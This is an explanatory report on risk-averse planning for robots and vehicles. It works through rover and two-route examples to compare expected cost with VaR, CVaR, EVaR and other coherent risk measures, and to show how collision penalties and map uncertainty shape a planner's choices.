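# Planning for rare collisions: expected cost, coherent risk measures and fuel budgets

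## What a planner minimises and what it does not know

Risk-averse planning is a family of methods for choosing the actions of a robot or vehicle when a few of the possible outcomes are very bad. For a rover among rocks or a car merging into traffic, costs such as time, fuel, wear and the occasional crash vary from run to run. The usual approach assigns a cost to every outcome and chooses the plan with the lowest probability-weighted average. That plan can include a small chance of disaster, because a rare disaster adds little to the average. Risk-averse methods replace the average with a measure that depends more heavily on the bad outcomes, and most of these measures come from finance.

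### A rover on a grid

Both approaches usually start from the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper from Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses an MDP in which a rover has to cross a grid of cells to reach a goal. The grid might be 20 by 20, with obstacles in a quarter of the cells.

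The *state* is everything the model includes about the present. Here it is the rover's cell, so there are 400 states. An *action* is a move towards one of the eight neighbouring cells. *Transition probabilities*, written T(s′|s,a), are the probabilities of reaching each next cell s′ after action a in cell s. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), a longer companion paper by Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, gives the rover a 0.7 probability of landing where it aimed and a 0.3 probability of sliding into an adjacent cell. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current cell and action, not on the path that led there. Each step has a *cost* c(s,a). In the longer paper, it is 10 for hitting an obstacle, 0 at the goal and 2 anywhere else, to represent fuel.

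A *policy*, π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Unlike a route, which is a list of cells and becomes useless once the rover slips off it, a policy also covers the cells that the rover enters only by accident.

One run under a policy produces a stream of costs, and their sum is the *cumulative cost*:

Z = c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + …

Z is random, so the same policy from the same starting cell can give a different Z on a run with more slips. The *expected cost* of the policy, J(π) = E[Z], is the probability-weighted average of Z over all possible runs. A planner that minimises J and ignores the spread of Z is *risk-neutral*.

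The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later costs. Both rover papers set it to 0.95, so a cost 50 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A collision at that distance, with a cost of 10, adds 0.77 to the total, which is less than the fuel for the next move. Discounting keeps the total finite on a run with no fixed end. With γ = 0.95 the weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 20, so a cost of 2 per step forever would total 40. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the work in most algorithms grows with 1/(1−γ), so problems with γ closer to 1 are harder to solve. A designer who picks γ for convenience also determines how much weight the planner gives to late collisions.

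### Chance and ignorance

A wheel that slips three times in ten does so by chance. The designer knows the odds, but no survey of the ground would reveal which step will go wrong. If an obstacle stands one cell to the left of its place on the map, its position is already fixed, but the planner does not have that information. The technical literature calls this second kind of uncertainty *epistemic*; this report calls it ignorance.

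Ahmadi and colleagues print a map of slopes in Eberswalde Crater on Mars, coloured in five bands from 5–10 degrees to steeper than 25. The map leaves ground uncoloured if it is flatter than 5 degrees or has no data. A planner that treated every uncoloured cell as flat could send the rover across ground that nobody has measured. On Earth, a planner may also not know what other people intend to do. A driver in the next lane may already have decided to pull out, but a car's sensors measure only position and speed.

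Engineers often use rules of thumb to handle what a planner does not know. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that builds an uncertain map from camera images and then shrinks the area it may enter. The robot can lose time on detours while a victim waits if it shrinks the area too much, or get stuck if it shrinks it too little. Past data help engineers choose how much to shrink the area, but the next disaster site may not resemble those data.

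Random slipping and uncertainty about the soil can give the same expected cost but very different probabilities of a high cost. Suppose that the rover must take ten steps across a slope and that each slip wastes the same amount of energy. On known ground it slips with probability 0.3 at every step. On unknown ground the soil is equally likely to be all firm, with a slip probability of 0.1, or all loose, with a slip probability of 0.5. The expected number of slips is three in both cases, and the expected cost is the same with or without discounting. However, six or more slips happen in about 5% of runs on the known slope and about 19% on the unknown one, because independent slips partly average out over ten steps, while loose soil raises the slip probability at every step.

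The same contrast affects how hard the planning problem is to solve. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities as random. In their static version the probabilities are drawn once and stay fixed for the whole run, like the soil above; in their resampled version they are drawn again at every step. Even when the objective is a plain average over the plausible models, the static version is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. Ordinary step-by-step methods solve the resampled version efficiently. A modeller who redraws the soil at each step for speed is treating ignorance as chance and loses the 19%.

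### What a partially observable model adds

Some ignorance shrinks as the robot moves. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP with two additions: a set of observations, and a probability O(o|s) of receiving observation o when the true state is s. The robot no longer has direct access to the state. In its place it keeps a *belief* b, a probability for every possible state, and Bayes' rule updates that belief after each action a and observation o:

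new b(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) · old b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the last move, and the factor in front adjusts that prediction for the sensor reading. On the slope with unknown soil, the state would include the soil type and the slips would be the observations. After three slips in the first four steps, the belief that the soil is loose rises from 50% to about 99%, and a sensible policy is to turn back. In the longer of the two rover papers, the obstacles' positions are hidden. From an adjacent cell, the rover identifies the true position with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets a reading distributed over nearby cells.

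Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because beliefs form a continuum, and an exactly optimal policy over them can need unlimited memory. Ahmadi and colleagues instead use controllers with a few internal memory states, at most six in their experiments.

A POMDP also represents only the uncertainty that its designer specified, as a list of possibilities with a starting probability for each. In their fully observed experiments, Ahmadi and colleagues deliberately left obstacle shifts out of the model. They computed a policy on a nominal map, then moved certain single-cell obstacles to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 in one paper and 0.3 in the other. Maintaining a belief does not remove the problem of averaging either, because under an expected-cost objective a 2% belief in a hidden rock adds only 2% of the collision cost.

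### Why the average became the default

Expected cost is by far the most common objective in robotics. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that where risk matters, this choice seldom has a better justification than mathematical convenience. That convenience is considerable, though, and explains much of what follows.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost still to come from cell s. Bellman's equation ties each cell to its neighbours:

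V(s) = minₐ { c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

The Bellman equation holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because averaging first within each possible next cell and then across the cells gives the overall average. Suppose any move from a cell costs 2 and the discount factor is 0.95. Going east leads to a cell with V = 5 with probability 0.7, and to a cell beside a rock, where V = 14, with probability 0.3, so the average V is 7.7. Going north always leads to a cell with V = 8. The expected cost is 2 + 0.95 × 7.7 = 9.3 for east and 2 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.6 for north. The planner therefore goes east, and the 14 affects its choice only through the average of 7.7.

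The comparison needs only the values of the neighbouring cells, so a computer can start from any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly to the whole grid. Grand-Clément shows that each sweep of the grid multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.95 about 135 sweeps reduce it by a factor of 1,000. The resulting policy can be deterministic and the same at every time step. It is optimal from every starting cell, and using memory or randomness would not improve it.

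There is also a route through linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear inequalities. The values V(s) are the largest numbers that satisfy

V(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)   for every state s and action a.

The 20-by-20 grid gives 400 unknowns and 3,200 inequalities, which is a small problem for a modern solver. Ahmadi and colleagues, who added a fuel limit, solved their expected-cost version in 1.6 seconds on a laptop. The same grid took 10.5 seconds with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The expected-cost answer was exact, while the CVaR method guarantees only a lower bound on the best achievable value.

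Much of this structure is lost when the objective is not expected cost. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of discounted risk-sensitive problems to the best policy possibly changing over time, so that one fixed rule per cell is no longer enough. Benyamine and colleagues study the case where the transition probabilities are not known, using risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the result. They prove that, under mild further conditions, the step-by-step method works only for the worst plausible model, the best one and the average, which leaves out CVaR.

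Besides being convenient, minimising the average makes sense over a great many runs, because the mean cost per run settles near J(π). A company with thousands of delivery robots and a budget for repairs can therefore reasonably minimise it. Ahmadi and colleagues accept the criterion for that situation but reject it for missions that one large deviation would end. A single rover on Mars, for example, has no later runs to average out a loss.

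The traditional alternative was to plan for the worst case. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, say this approach has been very successful in aerospace and typically requires known bounds on the disturbances. Without good bounds, it tends to make a system too cautious to act. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that would never leave the garage because its goal is never to crash.

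### From finance to robots

The search for something between the average and the worst case is older than robotics. Wang and Chapman trace it back to Daniel Bernoulli's work on utility in 1738, and to Harry Markowitz, who in the 1950s used variance as the measure of risk in a financial portfolio. It reached sequential decisions with Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). Their objective was the certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker would accept in exchange for the gamble. For costs, it takes the form

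(1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)],

where a larger positive θ means more aversion to risk. For small θ this is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. An exponential turns a sum of costs into a product, and that keeps the calculation step by step. Discounting spoils the arrangement, because costs t steps ahead shrink by γᵗ and the effective aversion shrinks with them. By step 50, at γ = 0.95, the planner has only 8% of its original θ and is close to risk-neutral. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, could still describe the field's criteria as historically risk-neutral.

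Researchers in finance then asked what rules a sound measure of risk must satisfy, rather than what a decision-maker prefers. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three co-authors set out four such rules and called a measure that obeys them *coherent*. CVaR, which took its modern form in the early 2000s, is coherent, but value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest cost that outcomes exceed with probability at most α, is not.

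Bank regulators followed about fifteen years later. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses, had brought market risk into its rules in 1996. After the financial crisis it consulted on an overhaul, publishing papers in May 2012, October 2013 and December 2014. Its final text, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), moved from VaR to expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. The Basel Committee (2016) explained in its announcement that the change was meant to capture "tail risk" prudently in periods of market stress. Majumdar and Pavone date the change to 2014, when the Committee was still consulting.

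Robotics took up the idea at about the same time. Ahmadi and colleagues build on work that includes a 2015 method by Yinlam Chow and colleagues for minimising CVaR in an MDP, and a 2016 robotics conference paper on average value-at-risk, another name for CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone then argued in 2017 that robots need agreed rules for measuring risk, as banks have. They adopted the four rules of coherence and added two. They start by assuming that all costs are in money. A bank's costs already are, but for a robot somebody has to decide what a collision is worth in units of fuel. In 2024 Akella and colleagues surveyed tail risk measures across planning, control and verification, with case studies that include underground robots.

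## Checking whether the average hides a rare collision

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. Route A goes through a narrow gap and costs 20 in time and fuel, but on 1% of runs the robot has a collision there, which adds 100. Route B goes around the gap and always costs 22. The expected cost of A is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 120 = 21, so a risk-neutral planner chooses A because it costs 1 less on average.

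A costs 21 on average, but ninety-nine runs in a hundred cost 20 and the other one costs 120. Choosing A may still be sensible, as it would be for a large fleet with cheap repairs. If it is a mistake, the cause is one of four faults. Each needs a different fix, and a short calculation helps to tell them apart.

### The break-even rule

Call the collision probability p and the collision penalty M. Route A has the lower expected cost as long as

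20 + p × M < 22, which is the same as p × M < 2.

The risky route, A, has the lower expected cost when its collision probability p times the penalty is less than the detour (the extra cost of the safer route, B). With a detour of 2 and a penalty of 100, A is better at any probability below 2%. With the same detour and a probability of 1%, A is better at any penalty below 200. If B also carries some collision risk, p is A's collision probability minus B's.

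A risk-neutral planner weighs a possible loss only by its probability times its size. A 1% chance of losing 100, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 and a guaranteed loss of 1 each add 1 to the expected cost, so the planner treats them alike.

The rule also gives the collision rate implied by a chosen penalty. A designer who sets the penalty at 100 has accepted one collision in 50 trips in exchange for saving 2 per trip, even if nobody has written that figure down.

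### A collision penalty that is too low

Suppose that a collision would really cost 300, because it wrecks the robot. Route A then costs 23 on average, and the planner should take B. It takes A only because somebody entered a penalty of 100. We can catch this error before running any simulation by dividing the detour by the penalty and asking the people who would bear the consequences of a collision whether they accept the resulting probability.

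Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on published work. They collected 19 papers that train driving policies by reinforcement learning, where a reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and studied ten closely. Nine gave enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher score.

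They then worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. This "indifference point" comes from the break-even rule, with staying parked in place of route B. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would score at least as well driving as parked if its crash rate were 2,000 times their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, to which road standards do not apply, but leaving it out hardly changes the result.

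One argument for low penalties is that a heavy one can teach an unskilled policy that never moving is safest, and learning then stops. Knox and colleagues reply that how much leniency a learner needs depends on how well it currently drives. A designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value during training.

Later work still leaves the designer to choose the size of the collision penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty set by hand, along with variants that grow with the damage or the speed at impact. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps a hand-set collision penalty and adds another for driving too close to other vehicles or obstacles, which gives the learner a warning before contact.

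The effective penalty for a collision also depends on what else the robot loses or avoids by crashing. In *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019), a move costs 1 and hitting an obstacle costs only 10. But the collision also ends the run, so the robot loses the reward of 80 it would have collected at the goal, and the effective penalty is closer to 90. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) set the collision cost at 40 moves, partly because larger penalties take longer to compute. Their collision also ends the mission, so a crash at the start spares the robot about 18 in discounted travel costs, and the net penalty is only about 22.

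Discounting also raises the break-even probability. At a discount factor of 0.95, a collision 14 steps after the detour counts as 49 instead of 100, so the break-even probability goes from 2% to about 4%.

### A probability that comes from one map

The 1% is also an estimate. Suppose the planner computed it on a nominal map, a single best guess, in which a rock is far from route A and only a bad wheel slip would cause a collision. If the rock is closer than the map shows, the true probability might be 3%. Route A's expected cost then rises to 23, and B is the better choice.

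The planner's own cost distribution will not reveal collisions caused by map errors, because it is computed from the same map. They show up as a collision rate above the planned one, either in the field or on deliberately altered maps. When Chow and colleagues moved obstacles by one cell at random, a risk-neutral policy computed on the unaltered map failed in over 120 of 400 runs.

*Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) describes a Mars rover whose shortest route crosses Séítah, a region that may be impassable, while longer routes use known ground. If the rover finds its way blocked, it has to backtrack and take another route. A planner whose single map marks Séítah as passable doesn't account for that backtracking.

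The remedy is to plan over several possible maps, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rock is where the map shows it, which gives a collision probability of 1%, and a 20% chance that it is closer, which gives 11%. The average collision probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The planner now calculates a cost of 23 for route A and chooses B.

### Averaging over maps is still risk-neutral

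A planner that averages over maps minimises

Σₘ b(m) · E[Z | m],

where b(m) is the probability it gives to map m. This is still an expected cost, and the planner is still risk-neutral. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the same objective for rewards, then pass the result through a utility function that can bend it towards caution or towards risk. When the function leaves its input unchanged, they note, the policy is risk-neutral. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) even has a name for a planner that updates its belief about the model and still averages: a "risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive MDP".

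If the chance that the rock stands closer is instead 5%, the average collision probability is 1.5%, route A costs 21.5, and the planner takes A again, even though there is a 5% chance that the gap carries an 11% risk of collision. The planner has used everything it knows and calculated correctly. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, warn of the same effect when a robot is unsure of its own state, where an action can be safe in expectation but catastrophic for part of the belief.

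Accounts of risk-averse planning often treat these two complaints as one. Chow and colleagues argue that expected cost ignores both the variability of the cost and its sensitivity to modelling errors, and they offer CVaR as an answer to both. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also applies CVaR to both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it. One measure can guard against both. But a risk-neutral planner with better maps may be enough to deal with modelling errors, and the experiment with moved obstacles did not include such a planner.

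| Case | Collision probability | Penalty | Expected cost of A | Cost of B | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1% | 100 | 21 | 22 | A |
| Penalty corrected | 1% | 300 | 23 | 22 | B |
| Probability corrected | 3% | 100 | 23 | 22 | B |
| Fifty legs in a row | 1% on each | 100 | 1,050 | 1,100 | A |

If the collision penalty is too low or the collision probability comes from only one map, the inputs are wrong, and correcting them changes the risk-neutral choice. Attitude to risk matters only when the inputs are right and someone still objects to A. The two grounds for objecting are that the robot makes the trip only once, or that it makes so many trips that small risks accumulate.

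### A mission that happens once

With correct numbers, route A saves 1 per trip on average, but any single trip costs either 20 or 120. The standard deviation is about 10, so the saving becomes reliable only over many trips. Over 10,000 trips, the mean cost of A will lie between 20.8 and 21.2 about 95% of the time, which makes the saving nearly certain. Over 100 trips, there is about an 8% chance of three or more collisions, which would make A the more expensive route.

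Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the objection by asking whether a passenger would be happy to ride in an autonomous car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten would fit that description, and its nine safe trips don't help a passenger whose one trip ends in a crash.

The opposite case is a car that never leaves the garage because its planner considers only the worst outcome. Such a planner compares 120 for route A with 22 for route B and takes B, however unlikely a collision on A is. It would accept any detour up to 100. If route B also has a one-in-a-million chance of the same collision, its worst case becomes 122, and the planner switches to A, which is far more dangerous. Because it ignores probabilities, a worst-case planner chooses poorly on real roads, where no route is completely safe, unless it can choose to stay in the garage.

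*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that scores each candidate path against several predicted futures of the surrounding traffic. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, weighting the futures by probability gave an average collision rate of 0.17%, and using the worst future throughout gave 0.19%. Using the worst future for the first second and probabilities after that did better than either, with a rate of 0.07%. The recorded traffic could not react to the planned path, so these rates are better for ranking the three rules than for predicting crashes on the road.

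Even endless repetition does not always produce the average outcome. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average over all players grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, so over time almost every player ends up with next to nothing. *Beyond expected value* (2025) concludes more generally that expected return can poorly represent what happens to an agent on a single run. In the route example, costs add instead of multiplying, so a fleet that can pay for its collisions does eventually get its average.

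Whether a one-off mission is another case of a penalty set too low depends on what the 100 represents. If it expresses how much the operator minds a collision, it already includes any dread, and an operator who dreads collisions more should set M higher. If it is a sum of money, as Majumdar and Pavone assume, the caution has to come from the risk measure. They warn that shaping the costs to produce caution can turn into "cost function hacking". Either convention can work, but a designer who mixes them may count the operator's aversion to collisions twice or leave it out.

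### Small risks on many legs

Suppose the journey has 50 legs, each with the same choice between A and B. The break-even rule gives the same answer on every leg, so the planner always takes A. If collisions on different legs are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An operator who approved a 1% risk may not have expected a total that high. Keeping the risk for the whole journey to 1% would limit the risk on each leg to about 0.02%.

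The expected cost is correct here. It compares an average of half a collision per journey, which costs 50, with detours that would cost 100. Someone who rejects the plan finds a 39% chance of a collision unacceptable, whatever the journey saves on average. When an average hides a rare collision, the typical sign is a risk figure given without a unit, such as per time step or per run. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), collisions account for 0.06% of the time steps in one set of simulations, but 108 of the 600 runs (18%) end in contact.

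*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) uses the same formula, 1 − ∏(1 − r), to combine the risks r from several obstacles at one point, treating each obstacle as an independent source of failure. Each r is a score for closeness to an obstacle, based on an uncertainty that the user specifies, so the result is not a measured collision probability. The independence assumption also affects the result. If each of 50 legs has a 1% chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision ranges from 1%, when the collisions all happen on the same journeys, to 50%, when no journey has more than one. A badly calibrated sensor moves the figure towards 1% because it makes many legs fail together.

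It also matters whether a collision prevents later trips. Baumann and colleagues give a delivery robot 100 points per delivery, minus 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but over many trips the direct route almost surely destroys the robot. They present this as a failure of averages, which is partly right, but the 89 also omits the deliveries a destroyed robot can no longer make. With those included, the safe route has the higher expected total for any job of 23 trips or more, so even a risk-neutral planner would choose it.

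In a cost-based model, the same omission can make crashing immediately the lowest-cost plan. If a collision ends the 50-leg journey and costs only 100, crashing on the first leg costs 120 in total, while finishing safely costs 1,100.

### A checklist for the cost distribution

1. Look at the whole distribution of Z, including its worst runs. For route A the median is 20, the mean 21 and the maximum 120. A mean that sits above almost every run points to a rare, expensive event.
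2. Check that collisions occur in the simulation at all. The main simulation in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* produced none, so its highest cost level went untested until a second set of runs. At a true rate of 1%, 100 runs will show no collision 37% of the time.
3. Divide the detour by the penalty, and state the answer as trips or kilometres per collision. Compare it with a rate that the people at risk would accept.
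4. Compare the costs of three runs: one that succeeds, one that never starts and one that crashes halfway. The crash should cost the most.
5. Write down the penalty, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a run. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely described all of these thoroughly.
6. Recompute the collision probability on maps with shifted obstacles, and plan with the average over those maps before blaming the planner's attitude to risk.
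7. Multiply out the risk over the whole mission, and say whether each figure is per step, per leg or per mission.
8. If route A still wins, show the person who would bear the loss both outcomes, 20 and 120, with their probabilities, and ask whether avoiding the second is worth 2.

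## Choosing a risk measure

Someone may still object to route A after a designer has corrected the collision penalty and the collision probability. To meet that objection, the planner needs to summarize the distribution of the cost Z with a number other than its average. A function that turns this distribution into a single number is a *risk measure*, written ρ(Z). The expected cost and the highest possible cost are both risk measures. Many others lie between those two, and some of them lead to choices that nobody would defend.

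### Rules for a deposit

Majumdar and Pavone narrow the choice by imagining a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot starts work, its owner must deposit enough money to convince the agency that the owner can pay for fuel, wear and any repairs after a crash. The risk ρ(Z) is the size of that deposit. A risk-neutral agency would ask for 21 on route A, and an extremely cautious one would ask for 120.

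Whatever the agency's attitude, its demands should be consistent with one another. Majumdar and Pavone therefore restate for robots the four rules of coherence from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues' *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999):

- *Monotonicity*: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A car that costs less than another in sunshine and also in rain never needs the larger deposit.
- *Translation invariance*: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed c. A toll of 5 on every run adds 5 to the deposit.
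- *Positive homogeneity*: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for any β ≥ 0. If the owner counts in cents instead of dollars, the deposit becomes 100 times the number and no decision changes.
- *Subadditivity*: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). The deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

Some papers, including both rover papers by Ahmadi and colleagues, list convexity instead of subadditivity: ρ(λZ + (1−λ)Z′) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1−λ)ρ(Z′) for λ between 0 and 1. The two conditions are equivalent for a positively homogeneous measure. Convexity matters for computation because any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum.

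The exponential certain equivalent of Howard and Matheson, (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], violates the homogeneity rule. With θ = 0.01, the value of route A is 21.7, which is less than B's cost of 22, so the planner takes A. If the same costs are measured in units a tenth the size, A costs 200 or 1,200 and B costs 220. With θ unchanged, the value of A becomes 740, and the planner switches to B although the routes are the same.

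Majumdar and Pavone's two extra rules also come from finance. *Comonotone additivity* requires ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) whenever the two costs rise and fall together, that is, when (Z(ω) − Z(ω′)) · (Z′(ω) − Z′(ω′)) ≥ 0 for every pair of outcomes ω and ω′. If two robots' costs both rise as fog thickens, running both doesn't spread the risk, so the deposit for the pair equals the sum of their separate deposits. *Law invariance* requires equal deposits for costs with the same probability distribution. If sun and rain are equally likely, a robot that costs 1 in sun and 10 in rain needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 in sun and 1 in rain.

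### VaR, CVaR and EVaR on route A

Three measures appear again and again in risk-averse planning. Each has a tail fraction α, and the examples here use α = 0.05.

The formula for *value-at-risk* is:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

Route A costs more than 20 on only 1% of runs, which is within the 5% allowance, so its VaR is 20. That is lower than its expected cost of 21. VaR stays at 20 as α falls to 1%, then jumps to 120 for any smaller α.

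*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages the whole tail. In 100 typical runs of route A, the worst five are one collision at 120 and four ordinary trips at 20, so CVaR is (120 + 4 × 20)/5 = 40.

A common shortcut, given by both Akella and colleagues and the longer rover paper by Ahmadi and colleagues, defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR. On route A, VaR is 20 and every run costs at least that much, so the shortcut gives 21, the average over all runs. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 120. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that the shortcut works for continuous distributions, but that when the distribution has lumps of probability, one has to split the lump at VaR. On route A, the worst 5% consists of all the collisions, which are 1% of trips, and 4 of the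 99 percentage points of ordinary trips, so CVaR is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 40.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this bookkeeping and does not need VaR beforehand:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of { z + (1/α) · E[max(Z − z, 0)] }

The variable z can be read as a reserve that the owner sets aside before the run, with each unit of overspending charged at 1/α, here 20. The total is the reserve plus the expected charge. Raising the reserve by one unit adds 1 to the total and reduces the expected charge by 20 × P(Z > z). The owner should therefore keep raising it while the chance of overspending is above 5%, and stop at the VaR. For route A, the total is 59 with a reserve of 19, 20 + 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 40 with a reserve of 20, and 41.6 with a reserve of 22. The minimum is 40, at the VaR of 20.

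The formula made CVaR practical because a planner can minimise over z and its own decisions together. If the cost is convex in those decisions, the joint problem is convex too, and with a finite list of scenarios and linear costs it becomes a linear program. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous distributions for simplicity, but the formula also holds for distributions that put positive probability on single values, such as route A's.

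*Entropic value-at-risk* starts from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high cost for any t > 0:

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(tz)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a cost that Z reaches with probability at most α. Different values of t give different bounds, and EVaR is the lowest that they reach or approach:

EVaR_α(Z) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t) · ln( E[exp(tZ)] / α )

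For route A the expression is 321 at t = 0.01 and 104 at t = 0.1, with a minimum of about 97 near t = 0.058. It equals the certain equivalent, with t in place of θ, plus (1/t) ln(1/α). The minimisation chooses t separately for each distribution, so t changes with the units and EVaR stays homogeneous, unlike the certain equivalent with a fixed θ.

| Measure | Route A | Route B | Choice | Coherent |
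|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 21 | 22 | A | yes |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 20 | 22 | A | no |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 40 | 22 | B | yes |
| EVaR, α = 0.05 | 97 | 22 | B | yes |
| Worst case | 120 | 22 | B | yes |

Of the three tail measures, only VaR still favours A.

The gap between CVaR and EVaR is wide because route A's cost distribution is so lopsided. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) shows that for normally distributed costs, VaR, CVaR and EVaR all equal the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. At α = 0.05 the multiples are 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45. A designer who fitted a normal curve to route A, with its mean of 21 and standard deviation of about 10, would get 37, 42 and 45 for the three measures instead of 20, 40 and 97.

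Every coherent measure equals the expected cost under the worst distribution in some set around the planner's own, which is why CVaR can offer some protection against model error. For EVaR, the set contains every distribution whose relative entropy, a measure of how far it departs from the original, is at most ln(1/α), or 3.0 here. The worst of these raises the collision probability from 1% to 77%, so EVaR is 0.77 × 120 + 0.23 × 20, or about 97. No distribution in the set can give a positive probability to an outcome that had none, so if the map rules out a collision on route B, EVaR stays at 22. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a blind spot of EVaR at every α and develops a counterpart that accounts for distances between outcomes.

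CVaR has a different limitation, which is that costs below the tail don't affect it. Suppose a better motor cuts the cost of route A from 20 to 5 on 95% of runs and leaves the worst 5% unchanged. The expected cost falls from 21 to 6.75, but CVaR remains 40. EVaR falls to about 93.5 because it depends on the whole distribution. However, once the worst outcome has probability α or more, both measures equal its cost, regardless of the rest of the distribution. At α = 0.05, a route with a 6% chance of a cost of 120 and a route with a 50% chance of that cost both have a CVaR and an EVaR of 120.

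### Mixtures of CVaR

The six rules together single out a precise family. A measure obeys all of them exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα), where the weights ν add up to 1.

Expected cost is CVaR at α = 1, and the worst case is CVaR at α = 0. A designer who also cares about average performance can combine CVaR with expected cost. With weight w on CVaR at α = 0.05 and the rest on expected cost, route A has a risk of 21 + 19w, and the planner switches to route B once w exceeds about 5%. Any positive weight on expected cost also lets the better motor affect the risk.

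Majumdar and Pavone recommend this family, which they call distortion risk metrics. The name refers to a second way of writing them, which Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. A function g replaces the probability of exceeding each cost level with another probability. For route A this gives

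ρ(Z) = 20 + 100 · g(0.01),

so the planner takes A as long as g(0.01) is below 2%. That is the break-even rule again, with a distorted probability in place of the real one. Expected cost leaves the 1% unchanged. CVaR divides it by α, up to a maximum of 1, and gets 20%. The *Wang transform*, g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, gives about 9% when η = 1 and a risk of 29. VaR also fits the pattern, with a g that is 0 up to α and 1 above it, so the 1% becomes zero. A distortion measure is coherent only if g is concave, and a function that jumps in the middle is not.

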